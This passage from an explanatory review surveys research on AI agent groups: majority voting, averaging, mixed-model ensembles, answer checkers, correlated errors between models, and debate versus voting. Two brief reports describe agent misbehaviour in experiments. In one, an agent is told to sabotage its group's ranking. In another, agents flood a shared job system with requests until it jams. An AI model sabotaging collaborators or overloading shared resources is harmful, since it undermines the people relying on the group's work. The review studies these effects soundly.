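However, the prompts asked for the final answer before the reasoning, which is unusual and explains the low scores on school mathematics. Two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and r1-distill-qwen-14b, reasoned first anyway. Going from one agent to thirty raised their voting scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the changes for the other models ranged from −1.0 to +1.0. In a test on one model, making answers more random raised the at-least-one-correct rate but left the voting score unchanged, because the extra answers were spread over wrong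 ones. The near-zero gains therefore probably understate the benefit of voting for current models, which usually reason before they answer, though two small models are limited evidence.

Averaging did little better. On 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, the share of answers within a factor of ten of the reference value rose from 31.6% for one agent to 33.4% for thirty. About 87% of the squared error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from biases that all copies of a model shared on a given question, so averaging even infinitely many copies could remove only the other 13%. In one example, five copies estimated how far Australia's population would stretch if everyone held hands. Four gave answers about ten times smaller than the product they then worked out in their reasoning, and averaging those answers could not correct the error. More than a quarter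 of the reference values were implausible, but without those questions the shared bias still made up 82% of the error.

Mixing different models helped on estimates but not enough on questions with definite answers:

- Fortuna and Bertalanič chose the best mixed group of five on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its majority vote scored 83.2%, which was 22 points above its average member but below the 86.8% of its best member, gpt-oss-20b.
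- A group of five models from different developers, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fell 2.5 points short of its best member on the same benchmarks.
- On the Fermi problems, those five models exceeded their best member. The average error fell from 1.80 orders of magnitude to 1.45, or from a factor of about 63 to a factor of about 28.

The averaging condition helps explain the last result. The five models' errors were similar in size, from 1.80 to 2.08 orders of magnitude, and their biases had an average correlation of 0.61. For the most unequal pair, r² + 2ρr is about 2.7, just under the limit of 3. This calculation is rough because the limit assumes unbiased estimates, but it suggests that the gain could have disappeared if the weaker model had been slightly less accurate or the two models' errors slightly more correlated.

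### Mixed groups of stronger models

In experiments with larger and newer models, groups have mostly tied with or lost to their best member. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical exam questions to twelve models from six developers. A vote of all twelve scored 88.0%, statistically no different from the best model's 88.3%, and cost 10.2 times as much. They then tried every possible smaller group. The best group had four models and scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best model, but they could identify it only by looking at the results.

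*BioEVAL* (2026) found a somewhat larger gain on 359 bioengineering questions. The best group of five models scored 92.5%, against 90.0% for the best single model, a difference of nine questions. The paper calls this result an upper bound, which seems right because the group was chosen on the same questions it was scored on. One member of the group was a very small model with 0.8 billion parameters. Its votes may have helped because its mistakes differed from the others', but the group may also have come out on top by luck, since it was picked from many.

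Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoided this problem. They selected 200 groups of five from a pool of 38 models, favouring models whose responses to unrelated prompts differed in structure. They also identified each group's best member on one half of the benchmark questions and scored it on the other half. Per 100 questions, the average member got 65.5 right, a plurality vote 78.1 and the best member 84.7. Other groups of similar ability scored 76.8, so choosing diverse models helped, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the vote and the best member.

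The wide gap between the average and best members shows that these groups were very unequal, much like the voters at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in all 455 groups of three that can be formed from 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on a mix of easier ones.

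*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for a group made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents could read one another's answers and revise their own before voting, so this was not a pure vote. The group scored 87.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 85.9% for the best single model. It was also slightly ahead on following instructions (88.0% against 87.4%) and slightly behind on puzzles in story form (68.3% against 69.6%). The lead on GPQA-Diamond amounts to three questions, and none of the differences is statistically significant, so the fairest reading is that the group matched its best member.

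Matching the best member can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the science questions but scored 66.0% on following instructions, 22 points below the group. A cheaper alternative is a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Chen tried four routers, and none captured more than 9% of the gain possible with perfect choices. One router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

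### Different models or more answers from the best one?

As with copies of one model, part of a mixed group's advantage over a single agent may come from the extra attempts. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models draft answers and other models combine the drafts. Using only openly available models, the method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where an AI judge compares responses to everyday requests with reference answers. GPT-4 Omni, then a leading model, scored 57.5%.

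In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variety of models was responsible for the improvement. They kept the model that combined the drafts but replaced six drafts from six models with six from the strongest model, a method they call Self-MoA. The answer combined from the six models' drafts scored 59.1%, above the strongest model's single answer (53.1%) but below the answer combined from that model's six drafts (65.7%).

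Li and colleagues also tried 13 mixtures of three small models that specialised in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. On programming and mathematics, even the best mixture scored about 2 points below the relevant specialist working alone. On general knowledge, the best mixture beat the specialist by 2.7 points, but repeated drafts from the specialist did just as well. A mixture won only when they combined the three kinds of question into one test, and then by at most 0.35 points.

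Chen got the opposite result with six models of similar accuracy. A vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The mixed group won in all 60 random divisions of the answers, by between 1 and 5 points. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the lead shrank to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

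The two results are consistent because replacing an answer from the best model with one from another model makes the errors less alike but usually lowers the average quality. Li and colleagues' models differed greatly in quality, so the drop in quality outweighed the benefit of less similar errors. A developer with several nearly equal models has reason to mix them, while one with a clearly better model should usually ask that model again. There are also reasons to mix models besides accuracy. In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue for combining models partly because one model represents the diversity of people poorly, which a benchmark with one right answer per question can't test.

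### Selecting answers with a checker

Voting loses a right answer when too few agents give it. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, only Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that a star was too bright for a telescope's detector, and the group adopted the other three members' wrong count of detectable stars. A reliable checker would have selected the right answer.

Some tasks have a reliable checker. For formal proofs, it is a program called a proof checker, which tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, a group can submit any answer that passes, so its accuracy equals the rate at which at least one member is correct. This can work even when the agents are rarely right. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts include a success 63% of the time, and 500 attempts do so 99% of the time. A vote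 would almost certainly fail if the wrong attempts had any answer in common. With a checker, weak members can add a right answer but can't outvote one, so their only drawback is the cost of running them.

The checker must be very reliable when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts all right answers but also a fraction f of wrong ones. If the group submits the first answer that passes, that answer is right with probability

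p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

For p = 1% and f = 1%, this is only about 50%, and further attempts don't raise it. Lowering f to 0.1% raises it to 91%. For p = 30%, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers is good enough, because about 98% of the accepted answers are right. Tests for computer programs are often less reliable than proof checkers, since a faulty program may pass every test. Even a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended.

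It's also easy to overestimate what a checker would add on multiple-choice questions. At least one of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models was right on 96.5% of the medical questions, compared with 88.0% for the vote, but twelve agents guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 97% of the time. Chen put 79 of the GPQA-Diamond questions to a set of models both with and without the answer options. At least one model was right on each question when the options were given, but every model was wrong on ten of the questions without them.

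## How often are AI models wrong together?

Language models often make the same errors, which limits how much voting or averaging can improve on their individual answers. On one widely used set of multiple-choice questions, two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they guessed at random among the wrong options. Models from competing developers also share many errors, so a large group can be worth little more than two independent agents.

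### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. If they failed on exactly the same questions, both would be wrong on 20%. The error correlation ρ locates a pair between these extremes. For models with error rates q1 and q2,

share both get wrong = q1 × q2 + ρ × √(q1(1 − q1) × q2(1 − q2))

ρ is 0 when two models' errors are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same questions. At ρ = 0.5, the two models in the example are both wrong on 12% of questions, three times as many as if their errors were independent.

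Simple agreement is a worse measure of shared error because it rises with accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often.

Researchers also measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters for votes with several options, because three wrong agents outvote two right ones only if the wrong ones all give the same answer.

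### How many independent agents is a group worth?

The average of N independent estimates, each with an error variance of σ², has a variance of σ²/N. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N instead. The effective group size is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

effective group size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty agents with ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 30/15.5, or about 1.9, independent agents. Adding more agents can never raise this number above 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

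| Error correlation ρ | 5 agents count as | 30 agents count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

For copies of one model, which answer any given question independently, ρ reflects the fact that some questions are hard for all of them. If p is the model's chance of being right on a question and m is the average of p over all questions, then

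ρ = variance of p / (m × (1 − m))

The model in the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time on six questions and 20% of the time on the other four, has a ρ of 0.35, so thirty copies of it count as 2.7 independent agents. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) confirms this explanation on estimation problems. After the average error on each question in each run is subtracted, the correlations between copies are only −0.01 to 0.03.

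Fortuna and Bertalanič found values of ρ between 0.64 and 0.93 for their 13 models on questions with definite answers. At these values, thirty copies of one model are equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. The two models that reasoned before answering had a lower ρ than the others (0.66 against 0.81), which fits with their larger gains from voting.

Effective group size is exact for averages but can mislead about votes. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions of four equally common types:

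| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | all wrong | only A wrong | only B wrong | only C wrong | 75% |
| Second group | A and B wrong | A and C wrong | B and C wrong | none wrong | 25% |

In both groups, every model is right half the time and every pair has an error correlation of zero. The effective group size is 3 in both, yet the majority is right three times as often in one group as in the other. Correlations between pairs don't measure how often three or more models fail together.

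Chen found that all 67 models, drawn from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming. A developer who wants to know how much a large group could gain should therefore count the questions that every member gets wrong.

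### What predicts shared errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models. They also used those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes proprietary models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. (Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four.)

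Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

Three features predicted agreement on wrong answers:

- Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM.
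- Having the same base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. HELM lacks this information for many models.
- More accurate models agreed more, even after allowing for the other features. On HELM, the fitted equation predicts 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average ones.

The researchers found the same link with accuracy in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

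Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, as Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Two models could choose the same one without having much else in common. A mistake in the answer key can also make accurate models appear to share an error, since they will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Removing questions with implausible reference values from Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi problems lowered the average correlation between different models' biases from 0.63 to 0.41.

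Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They warn against concluding that the models are independent. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the method attributed shared failures to hard questions, but the correlation among those models reappeared when they added other developers' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation.

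The cause of the correlation matters for choosing a remedy, though not for predicting how much averaging will help. Adding another developer's model may fix a misconception that one family of models shares, but it won't help with a question that is too hard for every available model.

### Do better models share more of their errors?

On questions with right answers, most of the evidence suggests that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The leaderboard results point this way, and Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models by asking them which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs of responses, five small open models were right 66% of the time on average and had an error correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation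 of 0.56, so the three together count as only 1.4 independent models.

Ability may not fully explain these correlations. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the same three leading models were right only 71% of the time, but their correlation was still 0.60. Three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.32 on that set, close to the 0.29 of the small open models.

Models whose errors are more correlated can still share fewer errors. By the formula above, using the averages from the first set, two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two of the leading models on about 5%. But when one leading model is wrong, a second opinion from another helps less, because the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models.

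Errors can be even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, a group of models of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters.

The trend is different for open-ended writing. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families, using 25 measures of wording, content and layout. Counting only the measures that changed significantly, a model's answers to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of 22, while different models' answers became less alike on 14 of 21. These prompts have no right answer, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on errors, but it suggests that models are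 not converging in every respect.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can also cause trouble by making the same choice when any of several would do. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Those agents could talk to one another, yet the ones with similar projects ran into similar failures.

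These anecdotes are about one company's models, but *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found the same tendency across 105 models from more than twenty developers. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. Asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

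Parikh found no overall trend in conformity across releases after accounting for differences between large and small versions of models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, while Claude models did so until their fifth generation, then became less conformist. Exact matching of single words also avoids a weakness of earlier studies. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that a common measure of text similarity wrongly classed 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas as converging.

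A choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can do damage when every agent makes it. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second, which jammed the system. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Rare mistakes become more dangerous in the same way. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain bad decision, and their system can survive up to five of them. If the agents decide independently, more than five will make the bad decision about 0.3% of the time. If they always decide alike, all 30 will make it 5% of the time. The average number of bad decisions is 1.5 in both cases, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal the difference.

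Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, where each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the others are likely to do the same. In a simulation where each firm could hire one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when firms shared a model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from.

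### Ways to make errors less alike

Replacing copies of one model with different models is the best-supported way to reduce shared errors. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. The lower correlation raises the ceiling on effective group size from 1.25 to 2.4, which is consistent with the small gain Chen measured from mixing models.

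Choosing those models from different developers adds less. In Chen's pool, the correlation on a mix of easier benchmarks was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairs of open models judged claims to be true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly. The formula for shared errors shows that much of this overlap comes from the models' error rates, which pairing different families doesn't necessarily improve.

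A developer can reduce correlation much further by adding weak models, but this lowers the group's average skill. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading and small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective group size, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the first set of pairs, however, the mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the safety set, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The differences were only seven pairs and ten pairs, so neither result is conclusive. Effective group size is a poor guide here because it ignores accuracy, so it would be largest for a group that answered by flipping coins.

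Varying the prompts seems to do little to make models' errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues used two styles of prompt with each small model, and errors were no more correlated within a style than between styles. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent voters with each of three prompts. Prompts may matter more for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, differences between runs, some of which used different prompts, accounted for up to 11% of the error variance in six models. A group with mixed prompts might average out some of that variance.

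Sampling with more randomness makes answers vary more but doesn't make them more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the randomness setting for four models on Fermi problems, the spread of estimates for each question grew by 30% to 70%, but ρ stayed between 0.83 and 0.98 and accuracy hardly changed.

Giving agents different information is promising but less well tested. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly than in its experiments because they will have different backgrounds and contexts. This is plausible, since agents missing different facts should make different mistakes, but Anthropic did not measure the effect. Anthropic also suggests a forum where agents could agree on shared rules. This might have prevented the jammed queue, but communication alone didn't stop the agents from building the same two projects.

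Changing how models are trained might address the cause more directly. Parikh examined intermediate versions of openly available models and found that they converged on common answers mostly during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example responses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes training accurate models while limiting their joint errors. There is little evidence yet that such methods work for leading language models. Repeating the training with a different random seed isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues found that two versions of a model trained this way had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

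Developers can also tell agents to explore different approaches. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working on hard mathematics problems tend to stick to one line of reasoning. On 23 problems, independent agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% and a team of four solved 57%. A system that explored alternatives and had a team check promising answers solved 78%. Because this system added both exploration and checking, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making the agents' ideas more diverse.

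## Does discussion add anything to a vote?

When similar agents all see the same information, discussion rarely produces better results than a vote on their separate answers. It has helped more in groups whose members differ in skill, and much more when each member holds facts that the others lack.

### How a group discussion works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, made the case that language models answer more accurately after a discussion. The usual procedure has four steps:

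1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and the reasoning behind them.
3. Each agent writes a revised answer, using what it has read as advice. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The group submits the answer that most agents give in the last round.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, two agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent fails to solve the algebra, settles on 40 rubies by trial and error, and answers 225. The other works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answers 595. After reading this solution, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 only in the next round.

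In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model discuss a problem for two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote of three was right 69% of the time, and a discussion was right 82% of the time. On school mathematics, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

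This comparison gives discussion an advantage. Three agents who each answer twice write about as much as six agents who answer once, so a vote among six would have been a fairer comparison than a vote among three. Discussion's lead on school mathematics is within the margin of error, though its lead on arithmetic is harder to explain by chance.

### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussions among five copies of a model with a plain vote on five answers given without discussion. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks when every agent reads all the others' answers.

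| | One agent | Vote, no discussion | Two rounds of discussion | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The vote won with far less computation, so an equal budget could only have widened its lead. For Qwen, however, the result depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Without that benchmark, the two methods tie at about 73% for Qwen, while the vote still leads by 2.5 points for Llama.

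To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model each agent as assigning points to every possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total points. Each time the agent reads an answer, including its own, it adds a point to that answer.

Suppose five agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. Everyone then reads all five answers. On average three of them are right, which brings the tally to 6 and 4, or 60% again. If all five happen to be right, everyone's probability rises to 80%. If only one is right, it falls to 40%. In general, an agent with A points and a probability p of being right reads m answers, of which mp are right on average, and its new expected probability is

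(Ap + mp) / (A + m) = p

This quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. On average, agents with wrong answers persuade agents with right answers as much as the reverse.

Discussion can make the final vote worse. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round of discussion is right 66.7% of the time. The agents are as accurate on average as before, but they now tend to be right or wrong together because they have all read the same five answers. This may be why Choi and colleagues' groups scored lower after five rounds than after two, while their members' average accuracy stayed roughly level.

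The proof requires that each agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. In a mixed group, individual beliefs can drift up or down, though Choi and colleagues prove that a group-level measure of belief still doesn't drift. Their assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons is more questionable. The agent in the gem problem abandoned 225 because it could follow the other agent's working, not because it was outnumbered. If agents can recognise a sound argument, one agent with the right answer can persuade several with wrong ones, as happens when groups of people solve algebra problems. The theorem therefore shows only that discussion doesn't help when agents do nothing but count answers.

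Later papers describe several ways to get an upward drift:

- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the truth if agents weight each answer by its author's confidence and confidence is higher for right answers. More varied first answers help in another way, by raising the group's chance of success before anyone speaks.
- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to judge what they read, so that their private criticism favours the right answer.
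- *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theorem in which one response that strongly fits the truth raises expected accuracy in the next round.

All of these depend on at least one agent first producing a good answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that discussion helped more when the first answers included more correct ones.

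Choi and colleagues measured how much such a drift could help by preventing agents from changing a right answer once they had given it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%, but requires knowing the right answers in advance. They also tried two practical substitutes that nudge agents towards the majority's answer. After two rounds, these scored about 76%, better than ordinary discussion but no better than the original vote.

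### The same test with newer models

Choi and colleagues tested small models that are now old. A broader test by He and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, on six benchmarks where every agent sees the whole task. It compared three methods (group discussion, a shared board and an orchestrator) with a vote among independent agents that used as many tokens. None of the three beat the vote by a statistically reliable margin on any benchmark.

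On graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), discussion was between half a point worse and 2 points better than the vote, depending on the group's size. On software repair it was 17 points worse, but the comparison there was in effect with a single agent's repair, because votes can't merge pieces of code. The shared board and the orchestrator did even worse on software repair. That may be partly due to how the researchers adapted them, since an agent that had not recorded an answer when the run ended contributed nothing. Four copies of a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 89.9% on the science questions after two rounds, which was not reliably better than one copy.

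Adding a reviewer that picks one of the group's answers worked better. With the 27B model as reviewer and 9B models as members, the group beat the vote by 4 to 13 points on four benchmarks. But the reviewer was stronger than any member, so a vote among 9B models is too weak a baseline. With a 9B reviewer, the gain was clear only on web research.

### Discussion among unequal members

In a group of copies of the same model, no member is worth deferring to. Pappu and colleagues studied groups of four different models, where one member is usually much better than the rest. The agents first answer privately, then state their views in random order, discuss them for four rounds, and vote. The table gives results on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

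| | Vote, no discussion | Vote after discussion | Best member | At least one right | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
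| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% | 20.3% |

The groups fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the at-least-one-correct rate, though Pappu and colleagues describe these percentages as gaps to the best member. On four of the benchmarks, the groups were only half a point to 2 points behind their best member, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions. The only sizeable loss was on MATH-500, where the group consisted of four old models, the best of them GPT-4o-mini.

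Discussion also looks better in the table than in Choi and colleagues' results, beating the vote on every benchmark by 2 to 14 points. Each member of a discussion wrote at least six times and each voter only once, but more votes from the same four models would probably not have closed the gap, because the three weaker models could still have outvoted the strongest. Discussion seems to let some of the weaker models change their answers before the group decides. The groups therefore did about as well as their best member without being told which member that was, though they used several times as much computation.

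### Finding the expert and following the expert

A group can do worse than its expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows but doesn't use the expert's knowledge. Pappu and colleagues separate the two causes by telling some groups who the expert is. The resulting improvement measures the loss from failing to identify the expert. Any remaining gap between the group and its expert is the loss from failing to use what the expert knows.

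They ran this test on three exercises that psychologists use with human groups. In two, the group ranks 15 items by their value for survival, after a crash on the Moon in one and a fire at sea in the other. In the third, the group ranks four candidates for student president. One agent receives the expert information. The score is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the group's ranking and its correct position, so lower is better.

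| | Expert alone | Group, expert not named | Group, expert named | Group of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival exercises, even though the prompt told agents to adopt the expert's ranking and change it only for a clear reason. The explanation can't be that discussion simply garbles good information, because four agents who all had the expert information did about as well as one (last column).

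On the benchmarks, however, naming the expert helped a lot. Pappu and colleagues told each group which agent had the most expertise on the question, choosing one that had answered it correctly. This closed 55% of the gap to the at-least-one-correct rate on GPQA-Diamond, 75% on MATH-500 and 80% on SimpleQA. They conclude that using expertise is the main obstacle, but by their own definitions that is true of the survival exercises and not of these three benchmarks, where agents could often recognise or accept the right answer once they knew who the expert was. Real groups don't get this help, because identifying an agent that is right on each question requires an answer key.

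The transcripts suggest why groups wasted the expert's knowledge in the exercises. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side, in suits that control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point, then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. In the Moon and student president exercises, groups did worse when the other members proposed more such compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the gap) and better when they deferred more. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses, since a group that starts further from the expert's view has more to compromise about. Telling agents to copy the expert's ranking exactly reduced the error in the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

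Pappu and colleagues compared groups of two, four and eight agents and found that larger groups fell further behind their expert. But each group had only one expert, so the expert's share of the votes fell from a half to an eighth as the groups grew. The result is weak evidence about large groups in which several members are well informed.

In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, but the group's results barely suffered. They suggest that the agents' tendency to compromise, which weakens an expert's influence, also weakens a saboteur's. That is plausible, but the groups ended with a majority vote, which limits any single member's influence even without discussion. The test also had only one saboteur and three runs per condition.

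These findings may not carry over to current agents. The exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024 that had not been trained to work in groups. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromising, but they did not test models without that training. They also say that human groups, unlike their agents, perform as well as a known expert, but the human results come from earlier studies, not a side-by-side experiment.

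### When members hold different facts

When agents know different things, discussion can produce correct answers that none of them would have reached alone. A vote, or any other rule for picking among independent answers, can't score higher than pass@n, the rate at which at least one of the n answers is correct. A group that beats pass@n on the same budget must therefore have found correct answers that the separate agents missed. In principle, it could have done so by thinking longer rather than by talking. But thinking longer won't give an agent a fact that only another agent has, so discussion is the likely explanation when the facts are split among them.

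He and colleagues prove that pass@n is at most n times the accuracy of one agent. If an agent with a quarter of the facts is right 10% of the time, four such agents can't have a pass@n above 40%, which leaves a group plenty of room to do better. If an agent that sees everything is right 90% of the time on every question, two such agents have a pass@n of 99%, which a group can hardly improve on.

The test used HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile decisions. In each one, as in the experiments with human groups, the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option. Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B each held some of the decisive facts.

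| What the agents exchange | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents | Pass@n at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| Facts with comments attached | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

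Agents that forwarded only their facts beat pass@n by 31 percentage points. They also scored slightly higher than the 94.2% achieved by independent agents that had every fact and the same total budget. With two other Qwen models, forwarding facts beat pass@n by 16 and 18 points. All the methods in the table beat a vote, but a vote is a weak baseline on hidden profiles.

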